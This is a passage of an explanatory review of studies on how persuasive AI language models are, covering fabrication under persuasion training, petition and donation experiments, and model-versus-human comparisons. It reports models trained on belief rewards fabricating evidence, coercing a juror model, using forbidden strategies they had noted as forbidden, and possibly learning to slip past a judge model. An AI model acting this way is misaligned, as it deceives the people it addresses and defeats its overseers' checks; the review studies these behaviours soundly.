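| Instruction to use facts | up 2.3 points on average | from 78% to 62% for the March 2025 GPT-4o |
| Picking the best draft (open models) | up 2.3 points | down 2.2 points |
| Fine-tuning on successful conversations (open models) | no detectable change | up 4.9 points |
| GPT-4o of March 2025 instead of August 2024 | up 3.5 points | down 12.5 points |

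Methods with similar gains in persuasion differ widely in how much they reduce accuracy. Picking the best draft reduced accuracy only a little, while the instruction to use facts lowered the accuracy of one of the most persuasive models by 16 points. A sender who cares about accuracy therefore has some room to choose a method that reduces it less.

False claims may be a side effect of this kind of persuasion rather than the reason it works. When the researchers told one large open model to use made-up information, it became no more persuasive. Across all the conditions, the number of inaccurate claims did not predict persuasion after the researchers controlled for the total number of claims. *How do AI models persuade?*, a summary by the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI), which took part in the study, suggests that false claims may appear because a model that has to keep producing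 facts eventually runs out of reliable ones.

However, the experiment with made-up information is a weak test. The instruction raised the share of inaccurate claims by only 2.5 percentage points, so the two groups saw nearly the same mixture of true and false claims. More made-up claims might have increased persuasion or made people suspicious.

Hackenburg and colleagues also estimated the effect of combining the most persuasive model, instructions, personal details and training. The average effect would be 15.9 points, compared with 9.4 for the average condition, and would reach 26.1 points among people who disagreed at the start. Such a model would make 22.5 claims per conversation, 30% of them inaccurate, compared with 5.6 claims, 16% of them inaccurate, in the average condition. Multiplying these figures gives roughly seven inaccurate claims per conversation instead of one, and about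 sixteen accurate claims instead of five.

### Training on clicks

In advertising, companies openly and legally train models on recipients' behavior. *Improving Generative Ad Text on Facebook using Reinforcement Learning* (Jiang, Nikulkov and colleagues, 2025) describes a model that Meta built for its advertising tools. An advertiser types in text and the model suggests variations, which the advertiser can use, edit or ignore.

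The reward came from old advertisements. Advertisers on Facebook often try several wordings with the same picture, title and target audience, which gave Meta many pairs that differed only in their text. The researchers trained a scoring model to prefer whichever wording had the higher click-through rate. They had also tried having it predict the rate directly, but it was then worse at ranking similar texts. Reinforcement learning next adjusted the writing model to raise this quantity:

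training objective = predicted appeal − penalty for drifting from the original model − penalty for length

The first penalty limits how far the model can move towards odd wording that the scoring model scores too highly. The researchers added the second because training otherwise tended to produce advertisements that were too long, even though the scoring model had been trained on real clicks.

The trial ran for ten weeks in early 2024 and covered 34,849 advertisers in the United States. Meta randomly gave each advertiser either the new model or one fine-tuned to imitate well-written advertisements. The new model raised the click-through rate from about 3.1% to 3.3%, a relative gain of 6.7% (95% interval roughly 0.7% to 13%, calculated from the published figures). Training on clicks therefore probably worked, but the size of its effect is uncertain.

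Some of the extra clicks could have come from the larger number of ad variations rather than from better wording. Advertisers who had the new model created 18.5% more variations. This gave Meta's delivery system, which tends to show the variations that perform best, more to choose from. The distinction hardly matters to Meta, which wanted to know whether the tool as a whole was worthwhile, but it means the 6.7% may overstate the persuasive power of the text.

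Advertisers ultimately want purchases, but Jiang and colleagues also used clicks as a substitute because, they explain, purchases are too rare to make a steady training signal. A reader who clicks out of curiosity and leaves at once therefore adds as much to the reward as one who buys. The trial's main outcomes were clicks, views and the numbers of advertisements and variations, so it doesn't show whether the new text was more or less accurate than the old.

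Even clicks can be too scarce for training. Before building the system described earlier, Chen and colleagues tried ordinary preference training on 50,000 pairs in which a generated title had beaten the human-written one. The resulting model's titles beat human titles in only 42.1% of comparisons. Few products had many views after two weeks of testing, so many of the winning titles in the training data had probably won by luck. The researchers got their 1.11% gain after giving more weight to pairs with a large difference in clicks and to pairs whose result recurred in a parallel test. Someone without a large platform's traffic would struggle to train on real behaviour like this.

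### Training on simulated choices

Simulated audiences are cheaper than human ones. In *Moloch's Bargain*, El and Zou (2025) had two small open models write sales pitches, campaign statements and social media posts from real product descriptions, candidate biographies and news articles. Twenty simulated people, each a language model playing a character, chose between two versions of each text, and El and Zou fine-tuned the writing models on the winners. A second method also trained the models to predict the audience's comments. The reward was based on choices, such as which pitch to buy from, and these are closer to compliance than ratings of agreement are.

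Another model then checked the texts for problems such as claims that went beyond the source material. Most kinds of problem became more common after training, even though the writing models had instructions to stay truthful. The underlying rates were low, even where the relative increases were large. In one model's social media posts, for example, disinformation rose by 189%, from 1.7% of posts to 4.8%. In the other model's posts, it fell from 7.8% to 5.5%. Misrepresentation in the first model's sales pitches rose by 57% under one of the two training methods, from about 9 pitches in 1,024 to about 15.

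Those pitches also won almost no extra sales from the simulated buyers, despite the additional misrepresentation. This fits the idea that false claims can be a side effect of this kind of training.

El and Zou tested one of the trained models on people. Participants saw pairs of product descriptions and said which would make them more likely to buy. They picked the trained model's version in 520 of 925 cases, or 56%. Some of the improvement therefore carried over from simulated buyers to real people, at least in their stated preferences, since the test involved no purchases.

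### Reward for belief alone

The loss of honesty was much larger in the courtroom games of Wei and colleagues, where the reward was the rise in a juror model's belief in guilt and did not depend on the truth. The prosecutor model had a list of the evidence from the real trial and an instruction to be honest about what it presented. Fabrication is easier to identify in these games than in an open debate because specific facts can be checked against the list.

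Before training, the models made about one fabricated claim per game to a sceptical juror, who began with a 10% belief in guilt. After 100 training steps, they made more than six. They also raised the juror's belief by more. Both main models raised it by 0.86 after training, compared with 0.49 for the smaller model and 0.37 for the larger one before. Fabrication was more common when the juror was harder to convince. The smaller model fabricated evidence in 73% of games after training with a juror who started out undecided, and in nearly all games after training with the sceptical one.

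Some inventions were absurd. In a case about a sailor's stolen clothes, a trained model cited surveillance video from a pub, although the latest trials in the archive date from 1913.

Wei and colleagues tracked 11 strategies that they classed as misaligned. The three that grew most were false information (stating facts that appear nowhere in the evidence), misrepresentation (distorting a real piece of evidence) and what they call belief coercion (telling the juror what verdict or probability of guilt to reach).

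When the researchers compared 8,800 games, allowing for differences between cases, these three strategies were also among those associated with the largest rises in belief. Logical argument was associated with large rises too. The reward did not distinguish between honest and dishonest strategies that worked equally well. The larger model's fabrications also more than doubled in two tasks it had not been trained on, persuading a buyer to view a house and giving a patient advice about nutrition.

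The recipients in this study were models and the reward was belief, so a model trained to get payments or clicks from people may invent facts at a different rate. The juror model couldn't see the list of evidence, and its instructions said that whatever evidence the prosecutor revealed was true, so invention was bound to be rewarded. People often can't check a claim either, but they can doubt it. Whether simulated recipients can stand in for them is a separate question.

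The results with human participants are milder, and accuracy fell by 2.2 points when Hackenburg and colleagues picked drafts for their predicted effect on people. But picking drafts is a much weaker form of pressure than reinforcement learning, so the difference could come from the recipients, the method or both. The reasoning behind Wei and colleagues' result should apply to any reward that rises when a recipient accepts a false claim, including payments and clicks. It is therefore reasonable to infer that the result extends to human compliance, but their experiment did not test this.

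### Deception or hallucination

Wei and colleagues call a fabricated claim deception if the model can identify it as unsupported but presents it anyway, and hallucination if the model can't. To separate the two, the researchers asked the models whether claims they had fabricated were true facts about the case, once outside the game and once at the point in the game just before the model had used the claim.

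Fabrications from late in training were easier to identify than early ones, which suggests they may have become more blatant. But when the researchers gave the same claims to versions of a model from different stages of training, the later versions wrongly classified more of them as true. Training for persuasion had apparently made the models worse at distinguishing evidence from fabrication.

The models also made more mistakes when they were back in the role of prosecutor. Wei and colleagues interpret this as hallucination under pressure. The models could also be staying consistent with the role, since a model playing a prosecutor may defend a claim even if it would reject it elsewhere. The balance between deception and hallucination therefore depends on the stage of training and on how the models are questioned, so a single percentage for either would be misleading.

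### What reduced the fabrication

The mildest remedy was to tell the models which strategies were forbidden. Before any reinforcement learning, this cut the number of misaligned strategies per game by 6% for the smaller model and 14% for the larger. Adding fine-tuning on clean examples from OpenAI's GPT-5.4-mini raised the reductions to 45% and 16%. But the models quickly returned to misaligned strategies once training rewarded belief alone. In some games, a model noted in its written reasoning which strategies were forbidden, then used them in its argument.

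Changing the reward worked better. Wei and colleagues subtracted 0.3 for every misaligned strategy that a judge model found in a game. Because a sceptical juror's belief can rise by at most 0.9, three misaligned strategies would cancel the largest possible gain. After 200 training steps with the penalty and the list of forbidden strategies, the number of misaligned strategies had fallen by 57% for the smaller model and 55% for the larger. When the researchers started from models fine-tuned on the clean examples, the number fell by 72% and 61%.

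The penalty limited how persuasive the models became. With the penalty and the clean examples, the rise in the juror's belief grew by 31% for the smaller model and 49% for the larger. Without either, and with the standard instructions, it grew by roughly 75% and 130%. That difference would matter to a company that competes on sales, which may need a reason besides good intentions to accept the penalty.

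False and distorted claims were harder to remove than coercive language. This may be partly because the judge recorded only whether a strategy appeared in a game, so six fabricated claims drew the same penalty as one.

The penalty may also have taught the models to write text that the judge would miss, since the same judge model supplied both the penalties and the final counts. Wei and colleagues had people review the judge's verdicts on 30 games, including some played by models trained with the penalty, and the reviewers agreed with it 95% of the time. Most of the improvement is therefore probably real, although 30 games is a small sample.

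The researchers also tried training the models to identify fabricated claims while they learned to persuade. The models became almost perfect at it but used about as many misaligned strategies per game as before. Training with the penalty reduced the misaligned strategies but didn't make the models much better at identifying fabrications.

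## Choosing what to measure: opinions or actions

Most of the gains in the previous section were gains in agreement, from real people or simulated jurors. A method that raises agreement may not also bring in signatures or payments, so anyone judging a claim that some text is persuasive needs to know which outcome the researchers measured.

### From ratings to money

The usual outcomes run roughly from the furthest from a costly act to the nearest:

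1. Rated persuasiveness: readers score the message itself, for example on how convincing it is.
2. Attitude: readers say how far they agree with a claim or support a cause.
3. Intention: readers say whether they will do what the message asks.
4. Click: readers follow a link, the usual outcome in phishing tests.
5. Signature: readers put their name and email address to something.
6. Money: readers pay or donate.

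The order is rough, since giving away 5p is a smaller sacrifice than signing a petition that an employer might see. Researchers often measure only the items near the top of the list because anyone can fill in a rating scale, while few people sign a petition or give money.

Rated persuasiveness is the weakest substitute for action. In October 2023, after a trial period, the petition site Change.org gave all its users in the United States, Great Britain and Canada a tool that drafts petitions with an OpenAI model. Australian users got it eleven weeks later. *Introducing AI to an Online Petition Platform Changed Outputs but not Outcomes* (Corpus, Gilbert and colleagues, 2025) used the delay to compare trends between the countries. The typical petition became about 50% longer, and independent raters judged petitions written with access to the tool more persuasive than earlier ones by a large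 margin (0.86 standard deviations). But the share of petitions that reached ten signatures did not rise, and neither did the share that drew a comment within 30 days (estimated change −2.5 percentage points, 95% interval −6.4 to 1.3).

The tool may have changed more than the wording. Corpus and colleagues suggest that people feel less attached to a petition drafted by a tool and share it less, which would mean fewer readers saw it. They also found that higher-rated petitions tended to do better before the tool arrived, and that this link weakened or reversed afterwards. Perhaps good writing had been a sign of a committed campaigner until the tool helped less committed campaigners write well too. If so, a rating that predicts action for human-written text may not predict it for model-written text.

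*People prefer AI to human advice in multi-turn conversations* (Maier, Wong and colleagues, 2026) found a similar mismatch among roughly 420 people deciding how much of a possible £97 lottery prize to give to a malaria charity. Participants rated ChatGPT's advice as far more convincing than another participant's. On average, they pledged £25.80 after talking to ChatGPT, £28.30 after talking to a person and £30.40 with no advice. These differences could be due to chance. The result doesn't show that convincing advice fails to change behaviour, because ChatGPT had no instruction to persuade anyone, and when the human and AI advisers suggested an amount, both suggested about £36 on average.

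### The petition experiments

*Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions* is the most direct comparison of attitudes with actions. Kobi Hackenburg, Luke Hewitt and colleagues, several of whom had also worked on the *Science* study, released it in April 2026. They recruited 14,779 adults in the United Kingdom for two experiments, and some took part in both.

Each participant first rated their support for one of eight real petitions and for the organisation behind it. The subjects included nuclear weapons, the voting system and the treatment of pigs. Participants then chatted with a leading language model for about seven minutes. For roughly four in five of them, the model had instructions to get them to sign the petition without revealing that it was trying to persuade them. The rest, a control group, discussed an unrelated topic such as recycling. Everyone then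 rated the petition and the organisation again and had the chance to sign.

People who said they wished to sign could go on to a separate page, where they had to enter their first name, surname and email address, agree to receive updates from the organisation and press the button. They could give up at any point, and only those who finished counted as having signed. The researchers did not store the names, so they presumably could not have spotted a false one.

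The conversations raised the signing rate by 12.8 percentage points in the first experiment (8,000 participants, September 2025) and by 19.7 points in the second (9,950 participants, March 2026). Faisal (2026), in *AI Now Out-Persuades Champion Debaters and Professional Fundraisers*, reports that the rate rose from about 21% to about 40%. If the conversations deterred nobody from signing, they persuaded about a quarter of the people who would not otherwise have signed, and accounted for about half of the signatures in the persuaded group.

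The rise from 12.8 to 19.7 points is hard to interpret because the second experiment used some newer models, two new petitions and mostly different instructions. One instruction, to provide information about the issue, appeared in both. Its effect was about 12 points in the first experiment and 16 in the second, so better instructions probably don't explain the whole increase.

The figures also don't isolate the models' skill. The control group never discussed the petition, so the results include any effect of just spending seven minutes on the subject. Another group that read a plain description of the petition for the same length of time would have helped to separate that effect from the models' skill.

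The conversations had a smaller effect on how much money people gave or raised. In the first experiment, participants received a bonus of between 50p and £4 and could give some of it to the organisation. Those who had discussed the petition gave 8p more on average, or 4.9 percentage points more of the bonus. In a repetitive task that earned the organisation 3p a click, the conversations led to only 2.3 extra clicks out of a possible 100, and this difference was no longer reliable when the researchers left out the petition on child poverty. The conversations had more influence on a choice that cost participants nothing, making them 11.3 percentage points more likely to leave the money raised with the organisation instead of switching it to another charity.

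### Eight strategies for getting a signature

The second experiment compared eight strategies, with about 1,000 people in each group.

| Strategy | What it draws on | Effect on signing, in percentage points |
|---|---|---|
| Combined | Any of the other seven, as the model chooses | +23.7 |
| Implementation intentions | Concrete plans for acting | +21.2 |
| Commitment escalation | Small agreements that lead to larger ones | +20.6 |
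| Emotional activation | Empathy and moral outrage | between 16.2 and 20.6 |
| Identity labelling | A view of oneself as someone who acts on their values | between 16.2 and 20.6 |
| Anticipated regret | How it would feel not to have acted | between 16.2 and 20.6 |
| Impact information | Evidence of what one person's action achieves | between 16.2 and 20.6 |
| Issue information | Facts and evidence about the cause | +16.2 |

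Participants' descriptions of their conversations suggest that the models generally followed the strategies, so a failure to follow them doesn't explain why the results are so close. With groups of this size, two strategies have to differ by a little over four points before chance is an unlikely explanation. The combined strategy clearly did better than issue information, but its lead over implementation intentions could easily be due to chance.

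In *Message Design Choices Don't Make Much Difference to Persuasiveness*, O'Keefe and Hoeken (2021) reviewed meta-analyses of comparisons between two ways of writing a message. They found that the typical difference in persuasiveness was small, a correlation of about .10, and that the version that was better on average could still do worse in a particular case.

### Did the same conversations change opinions and actions?

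Issue information was the least effective strategy for getting people to sign the petition, although it was among the best for raising support for it. To see whether this mismatch was general, the researchers correlated each experimental condition's effect on support with its effect on signing. If the conditions that changed opinions most also produced the most signatures, the correlation would be close to 1. It was 0.05 across the 15 conditions of the first experiment (five models, each with three kinds of instruction) and 0.18 across the eight strategies of the second.

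Fifteen points are very few for estimating a correlation, and eight are fewer still. The standard way to calculate an interval converts the correlation r to another scale, on which the error depends only on the number of points n:

z = ½ × ln((1 + r) / (1 − r)), with a standard error of 1 / √(n − 3)

For the first experiment, z is 0.05 and the standard error is 0.29, so its 95% interval runs from −0.52 to 0.62. Converted back to a correlation, the interval runs from −0.47 to 0.55. The table gives the same calculation for the other correlations, including those with how much participants said they had learned. The intervals are approximate, partly because conditions that share a model are not fully independent.

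| Correlation across conditions | First experiment (15 points) | Second experiment (8 points) |
|---|---|---|
| Effect on support and effect on signing | 0.05 (−0.47 to 0.55) | 0.18 (−0.60 to 0.79) |
| Learning and effect on support | 0.87 (0.65 to 0.96) | 0.85 (0.36 to 0.97) |
| Learning and effect on signing | −0.15 (−0.61 to 0.39) | −0.16 (−0.78 to 0.61) |

The researchers accurately report "no evidence of a correlation", but both experiments are compatible with a moderate positive correlation of 0.5 or a moderate negative one. The first experiment does count against the very close match that testers would need to measure opinions instead of signatures.

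Even that conclusion needs some caution, because random error in the individual effects pulls a correlation towards zero. Each condition in the first experiment had only about 430 people, so its effect on signing is uncertain by plus or minus four or five points. The second experiment had larger groups, and the published test of differences between strategies implies that roughly two-thirds of the variation in signing was real rather than random error, but the experiment compared only eight strategies.

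The correlations also compare averages across conditions rather than individual people. Keen supporters may well sign more often than lukewarm ones in every condition, even if the condition with the highest average support brings in fewer signatures, as happened with the essay on mosquito nets in the charity example. *The Bots of Persuasion* (Genç, Niforatos and colleagues, 2026) found a hint of this among 360 people who discussed a donation with a chatbot. Participants' trust in the chatbot helped to predict their donations. Yet people trusted the pessimistic chatbots less and tended to give more after talking to them, although the chatbots' overall personalities had no detectable effect on giving. So even if people who like a message more are more likely to act, the better-liked message may not produce more action.

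The findings about learning are firmer. In the first experiment, the conditions in which people said they had learned more clearly tended to raise support more, and the interval for that correlation doesn't overlap with the one for signing. The randomised comparison of instructions fits this pattern. Telling the models to use information about the issue raised support by 0.20 standard deviations, compared with 0.07 for instructions drawn at random from a pool of 200, but it raised signing by 12 points, compared with 13 for the random instructions. Issue information still raised signing by 16.2 points in the second experiment, but it had no advantage over the alternatives for getting signatures, whereas it did for changing opinions.

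Costello, Pelrine and colleagues (2026), in *AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained*, found that models could substantially raise or lower people's belief in a conspiracy theory, depending on the models' instructions. When participants then wrote mock social media posts, the conversations against the theory had a large effect on what they wrote, while those in favour of it had little. The posts seem to have been harder to influence than belief scores, at least in one direction, though writing a mock post is not a real act.

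There is also strong evidence that attitudes and intentions can show which messages will change behaviour most. O'Keefe (2021), in *Persuasive Message Pretesting Using Non-Behavioral Outcomes*, compared results from 317 studies of 22 kinds of variation in messages. The relative effectiveness of messages was "strikingly similar" for attitudes, intentions and behaviour, and intentions were an especially good guide to behaviour. That is far more evidence than 23 experimental conditions can provide. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* also reports that AI's advantage in changing attitudes extended to real donations in a test against professional fundraisers.

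These results may be compatible with the petition experiments. If most changes in wording have little effect on any outcome, their average effects will look similar across outcomes. The petition experiments also compared signing with support for the petition, not with intention to sign it. *Does changing behavioral intentions engender behavior change?* showed that changes in intention overstate changes in behaviour, but a measure that exaggerates every effect can still rank messages correctly. When testers can't observe the act, asking people whether they intend to do it is probably better than asking what they think of the cause.

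### Persuading the unconvinced, mobilising the sympathetic

The petition researchers explain the mismatch with a distinction from election research. Persuasion, in this narrower sense, means winning over people who don't yet agree, while mobilisation means getting supporters to act.

They divided participants by their support before the conversation, counting anyone above 5 on the seven-point scale as a supporter. The conversations changed behaviour mostly among supporters and attitudes mostly among the other participants. The doubters and sympathisers in the charity example differed similarly. Someone who had never thought about pig farming may be impressed by a new fact about it but still not sign, while a long-standing supporter may sign simply because they are asked.

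Part of the pattern could be an artefact of the scale, since someone who starts at 6 or 7 has almost no room to move up. The researchers checked for this and concluded that it did not explain the difference. But the split was an exploratory analysis, and other explanations also fit. For example, supporters have little reason to refuse a request made during a paid study, so a wish to help the researchers would also produce more signatures from them than from opponents.

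If the account is right, the choice of participants matters as much as the choice of outcome. A test that recruits existing supporters and measures only their opinions will show almost no effect, even for a message that gets many of them to act. A test on opponents could show a large change in opinion from a message that gets very few of them to sign. Published averages combine the two groups in whatever proportion the researchers recruited, so an effect on signing measured in one audience may not carry over to another with fewer supporters.

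### Paid attention and small sums

The researchers acknowledge two main limits to their experiments. Paying participants about £12 an hour secured a level of attention that a campaign could not count on from people using its chatbot. The acts also required little of participants, so the results may not extend to more demanding ones, such as getting vaccinated or changing one's diet.

Giving in an experiment may not cost participants much either. In two experiments, Caffier, Stavrova and Kleinberg (2026, *Prosocial Persuasion at Scale?*) showed 1,300 Americans short appeals for six cancer charities. GPT-4.5 wrote half of the appeals each participant saw, and people wrote the other half. Participants could divide a 10-cent bonus between themselves and the charities. In the first experiment, the average model-written appeal received 14.2% of the bonus and the average human-written one 12.7%.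 In the second, the figures were 13.3% and 10.5%. The differences are unlikely to be due to chance, but they amount to less than a third of a cent per appeal.

All six appeals also appeared on one page and competed for the same 10 cents. The experiments therefore show which appeals received a larger share of a fixed sum. They don't show whether a charity would raise more money in total by switching to model-written appeals, because each participant saw both kinds.

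Caffier and colleagues also asked participants to rate how persuasive the appeals were, and the ratings only partly matched the donations. Participants rated the model's appeals higher and gave more in response to them. But in the second experiment, participants gave 13.7% of the bonus in response to appeals tailored to their age, sex, politics and religiosity, compared with 11.1% for generic ones, although their ratings of the tailored appeals were not reliably higher. The ratings alone would therefore not have shown the benefit of tailoring.

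Evidence can change where people give money when they are mainly deciding which option is better. In *Increasing the effectiveness of charitable giving with AI-generated persuasion*, 1,949 Americans divided $1 between their favourite charity and the Against Malaria Foundation, which the researchers had chosen for its effectiveness. A conversation in which a model argued for the foundation raised donations to it by 45.9% compared with a control conversation, and a single written message raised them by 28.7%. Participants could not keep the dollar, so the model only had to convince them that it would do more good at the foundation. Someone deciding whether to sign a petition can also do nothing, and facts about the cause may be less effective at getting them to act.

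## Comparing models with ordinary people

Researchers often compare a model's persuasiveness with a person's instead of using a control group. The result depends heavily on who the person was, what they stood to gain, and whether they wrote one message or held a conversation, so a claim that a model is "as persuasive as a human" means little without those details.

Caffier and colleagues varied the human writers while keeping the model's text the same. In their first experiment, 16 students with training in the behavioural sciences wrote the human appeals. In the second, 164 members of the public wrote them, with $10 prizes for the writers of the ten most effective appeals. GPT-4.5's appeals received 52.7% of the donated money in the first experiment and 55.3% in the second, so its lead grew from about 5 percentage points to about 11. The intervals around the two leads overlap, so the increase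 could be due to chance. If it is real, a likely reason is that untrained writers produce weaker appeals than trained ones, even with a prize to win.

Pay matters because people who get the same fee whether or not they persuade anyone have little reason to try hard. Format also matters, since Hackenburg and colleagues found that GPT-4o moved opinion 41% more in conversation than with a single 200-word message, and GPT-4.5 moved it 52% more. A model that can converse would therefore have a large advantage over a person limited to a single written message.

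### The average of twelve comparisons

*A meta-analysis of the persuasive power of large language models* (Hölbling, Maier and Feuerriegel, 2025) combined experiments that directly compared models with human persuaders. The search ended on 22 May 2025 and found 112 papers, seven of which met the inclusion criteria. These seven had 17,422 participants and gave 12 estimates of the difference in persuasiveness between models and humans. The pooled estimate was a Hedges' g of 0.02 (95% interval −0.05 to 0.09), so neither had a detectable advantage on average.

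Hedges' g expresses a difference between two groups in standard deviations, so that researchers can combine studies that used different scales:

g = J × (average with the model − average with the human) / pooled standard deviation

The pooled standard deviation measures how much individuals vary within the two groups. J is a correction that matters only in small studies. It equals 1 − 3 / (4N − 9), where N is the total number of people.

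One of the seven studies provides an example. Liu, Salvi and colleagues (2025), in *When Large Language Models are More Persuasive Than Incentivized Humans, and Why*, compared persuaders in a quiz. (Many papers cite an earlier version, which listed Philipp Schoenegger first.) On average, quiz takers followed a model's advice on 67.5% of questions and a person's on 59.9%. The standard deviations were 20.2 and 19.4 points, or 19.8 when pooled, and N was 697:

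g = 0.999 × (67.5 − 59.9) / 19.8 ≈ 0.38

The average person advised by the model therefore complied more than about 65% of those advised by a human.

A g value also depends on whether researchers treat each person's average or each answer as one result. The standard deviation of 19.8 points is for people's averages over ten questions. Single answers, which are either 0% or 100% compliant, have a standard deviation of about 48 points, and dividing the same difference by that gives a g of only 0.16. The meta-analysis lists this outcome as a "binary proportion", so its g for the quiz may be closer to 0.16.

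An average of zero could mean that models and people performed equally in every study, or that each did better in some of them. A statistic called I² helps to distinguish these cases:

I² = variance of the true effects / (variance of the true effects + variance from random error)

Hölbling and colleagues found an I² of 76%, so roughly three-quarters of the variation between estimates appears to reflect real differences between the studies. I² doesn't measure how large those differences are, but a rough calculation from the published interval, treating the 12 estimates as equally precise, puts most of the true effects between about −0.2 and 0.25. Models were therefore probably modestly more persuasive than people in some of these settings and modestly less persuasive in others.

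The meta-analysis doesn't reliably show which settings favour models. When Hölbling and colleagues examined the type of model, the format and the subject one at a time, none made a detectable difference. When examined together, the three accounted for 82% of the real variation, and conversation appeared to help models by 0.49 standard deviations. But the combined analysis estimated six numbers from only 12 results, and it also ranked GPT-3 and GPT-3.5 above GPT-4.

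The result for conversation is especially fragile. All the tests of GPT-3 and GPT-3.5 used single messages, and all the tests of Claude used conversations. Only GPT-4 was tested in both formats, in one study of political debates and another of health stories, so the estimate depends heavily on the difference between those two studies. Hackenburg and colleagues' randomised comparison is much better evidence that conversation makes models more persuasive, although it doesn't show whether conversation would increase people's persuasiveness as much.

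Of the 12 estimates in the meta-analysis, ten measure attitudes, one measures intentions and one, from the quiz, measures behaviour. Two of the ten attitude estimates are based on how persuasive readers thought the message was. The meta-analysis is therefore almost entirely about opinions, which can be a poor guide to whether people will sign or pay.

The pooled result is also out of date, because it covers models that companies have since replaced. Five of the estimates are for GPT-3 or GPT-3.5, and the newest model tested was Claude 3.7 Sonnet. The running average slightly favoured people at first and moved to zero as later studies were added, although those studies also used conversation more often. Most of the comparisons were with ordinary people, but researchers have since compared newer models with champion debaters and professional canvassers.

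### A quiz with money on both sides

The quiz study gave persuaders a reason to try hard and recipients a reason to resist bad advice. Liu and colleagues recruited 1,242 people online, of whom 888 took a quiz and were paid for correct answers. Each quiz had ten two-choice questions drawn from trivia, illusions and forecasts.

A fifth of the quiz takers worked alone. The others chatted live with either a human persuader or Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet (the October 2024 version). For each question, the persuader was randomly assigned to argue for the right or wrong answer. Human persuaders earned money when the quiz taker chose the answer they were promoting. Quiz takers knew that their partner could be a person or an AI and might not give helpful advice.

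| Persuader and aim | Quiz takers who followed the advice | Correct answers | Difference from working alone (70.2% correct) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude, right answer | 88.6% | 82.4% | +12.2 points |
| Human, right answer | 85.1% | 78.0% | +7.8 points |
| Claude, wrong answer | 45.7% | 55.1% | −15.1 points |
| Human, wrong answer | 35.4% | 62.4% | −7.8 points |

The compliance rates exaggerate the effect of truthful advice, because people working alone already got 70.2% of the answers right. The last column is closer to the persuasive effect. By that measure, Claude raised accuracy about one and a half times as much as the human persuaders did when arguing for the right answer, and lowered it about twice as much when arguing for the wrong one. Quiz takers still rejected Claude's wrong advice more often than they accepted it.

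The compliance rates for truthful advice are six or seven points higher than the accuracy rates. This is puzzling because, with only two options, following truthful advice should be the same as answering correctly. The gap is similar for Claude and the human persuaders, so it probably has little effect on the comparison between them.

The study is also limited as evidence about compliance, because quiz takers earned money only for correct answers and so had little reason to follow advice they didn't believe. A donor, by contrast, may give out of guilt or to end a conversation. The quiz answers, which are the only behavioural outcome in the meta-analysis, are therefore unusually close to a measure of belief.

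### How the lead changed, and why it might exist

Claude's lead over the human persuaders shrank during the quiz. It started at about 13 percentage points and fell by about one point with each further question, which would put it at about four points by the tenth. The human persuaders' success rate stayed level.

Most of the decline came from questions on which Claude argued for the wrong answer. Compliance on those fell by about 1.6 points per question, with no reliable fall when Claude argued for the right answer. Liu and colleagues suggest that people learned to distrust Claude. Compliance was 60.5% after a quiz taker had stayed at least 80% confident in the right answer while Claude argued for the wrong one, compared with 72.6% otherwise. With human persuaders, the same experience made almost no difference (59.1% and 60.0%).

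People weren't assigned to have these experiences, so those who had them may have been more knowledgeable or sceptical to begin with. That explanation is less likely because there was no similar gap with human persuaders, but this doesn't rule it out. If people do learn to distrust a persuader, this protects them best when they deal with it repeatedly and can recognise its mistakes, and much less when a sender needs only one act from each person.

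A follow-up study with another model, DeepSeek v3, found a weaker advantage over human persuaders. Quiz takers followed DeepSeek's advice on 62.6% of questions and human persuaders' advice on 59.3% of the same kinds of question, a difference that could be due to chance. DeepSeek was reliably ahead only when arguing for wrong answers, where quiz takers followed its advice 34.7% of the time, compared with 28.2% for humans. The follow-up reused the human persuaders from the first study, so differences between the two groups of quiz takers could account for some of the result.

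Liu and colleagues propose that confident language explains the models' success. Claude used more "maximizers", words such as "completely" and "totally" that express the extreme of a scale, and people complied more when persuaders used more of them. But in the analysis that considered five features of the text together, maximizers accounted for only an estimated 1.4 points of a roughly 8-point difference.

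Length may matter more. Claude wrote about 70 words per question and the human persuaders about 14, and in the same analysis the number of words accounts for 4.8 points. The interval runs from −1.4 to 10.9, so the data are compatible with length having no effect. Some of Claude's advantage may come from being able to write a paragraph in the time a person took to type a sentence.

These analyses are correlational because the researchers did not vary the wording while keeping everything else the same. Confidence can't be the whole explanation, since DeepSeek used maximizers more often than Claude but was less persuasive. Researchers later checked the confidence explanation against data from expert persuaders.

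### What the personalisation figures mean

A model can adapt its arguments to each recipient at almost no cost. Two figures often used as evidence that this works, 64.4% and 81.2%, come from *On the conversational persuasiveness of GPT-4* (Salvi, Horta Ribeiro and colleagues, 2025).

The study put 900 Americans into short online debates on questions such as whether students should wear school uniforms. Each participant argued for a randomly assigned side against either GPT-4 or another participant. Half of the opponents received the participant's gender, age, ethnicity, education, employment status and political affiliation. Participants rated their agreement with the proposition from 1 to 5 before and after the debate.

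Compared with participants who debated a human opponent without access to their personal information, those who debated GPT-4 with access to it had 81.2% higher odds of reporting greater agreement with their opponent's side (95% interval 26.0% to 160.7%). Odds are the chance that something happens divided by the chance that it doesn't, so this doesn't mean that 81.2% more people were persuaded. If 30% of participants would reach a certain level of agreement after debating a person, for example, the odds are 30 to 70. Raising those odds by 81.2% gives a probability of about 44%, an increase of 14 percentage points.

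The 64.4% figure is the odds of 1.812 converted to a probability (1.812 / (1 + 1.812) = 0.644). It means that, leaving out ties, the informed GPT-4 is more persuasive than an uninformed human 64.4% of the time. It does not mean that GPT-4 changed the minds of 64.4% of participants or won 64.4% of all debates.

Neither figure measures the benefit of personalisation, because the two groups differed in both who was arguing and what the arguer knew. Measuring that benefit requires comparing GPT-4 with and without personal information. The article originally reported that this difference was statistically significant, but Salvi and colleagues' *Author Correction* (2026) withdrew that result in September because of a calculation error. The corrected estimate is that personal information raised the odds by 48.7%, with an interval from −2.9% to 127.6%. The study is therefore compatible with either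 a large benefit from personalisation or none.

Dalmiere and colleagues misread the original figure, citing 81.2% as the advantage over a persuader without personal information. They describe a consensus that personalisation is decisive, but they personalised the texts for all four of their persuasion groups, so their experiment could not test whether it helped. The preprint, *On the Conversational Persuasiveness of Large Language Models* (2024), gives the figure as 81.7%, from 820 participants.

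The human opponents in this study were also a weak benchmark. Salvi and colleagues paid everyone about $3.15 regardless of how persuasive they were, gave them only a few minutes for each stage and often had them defend a view they did not hold. Defending such a view may not have mattered much, since the informed GPT-4 also did better in a smaller analysis of only the opponents who believed what they were arguing.

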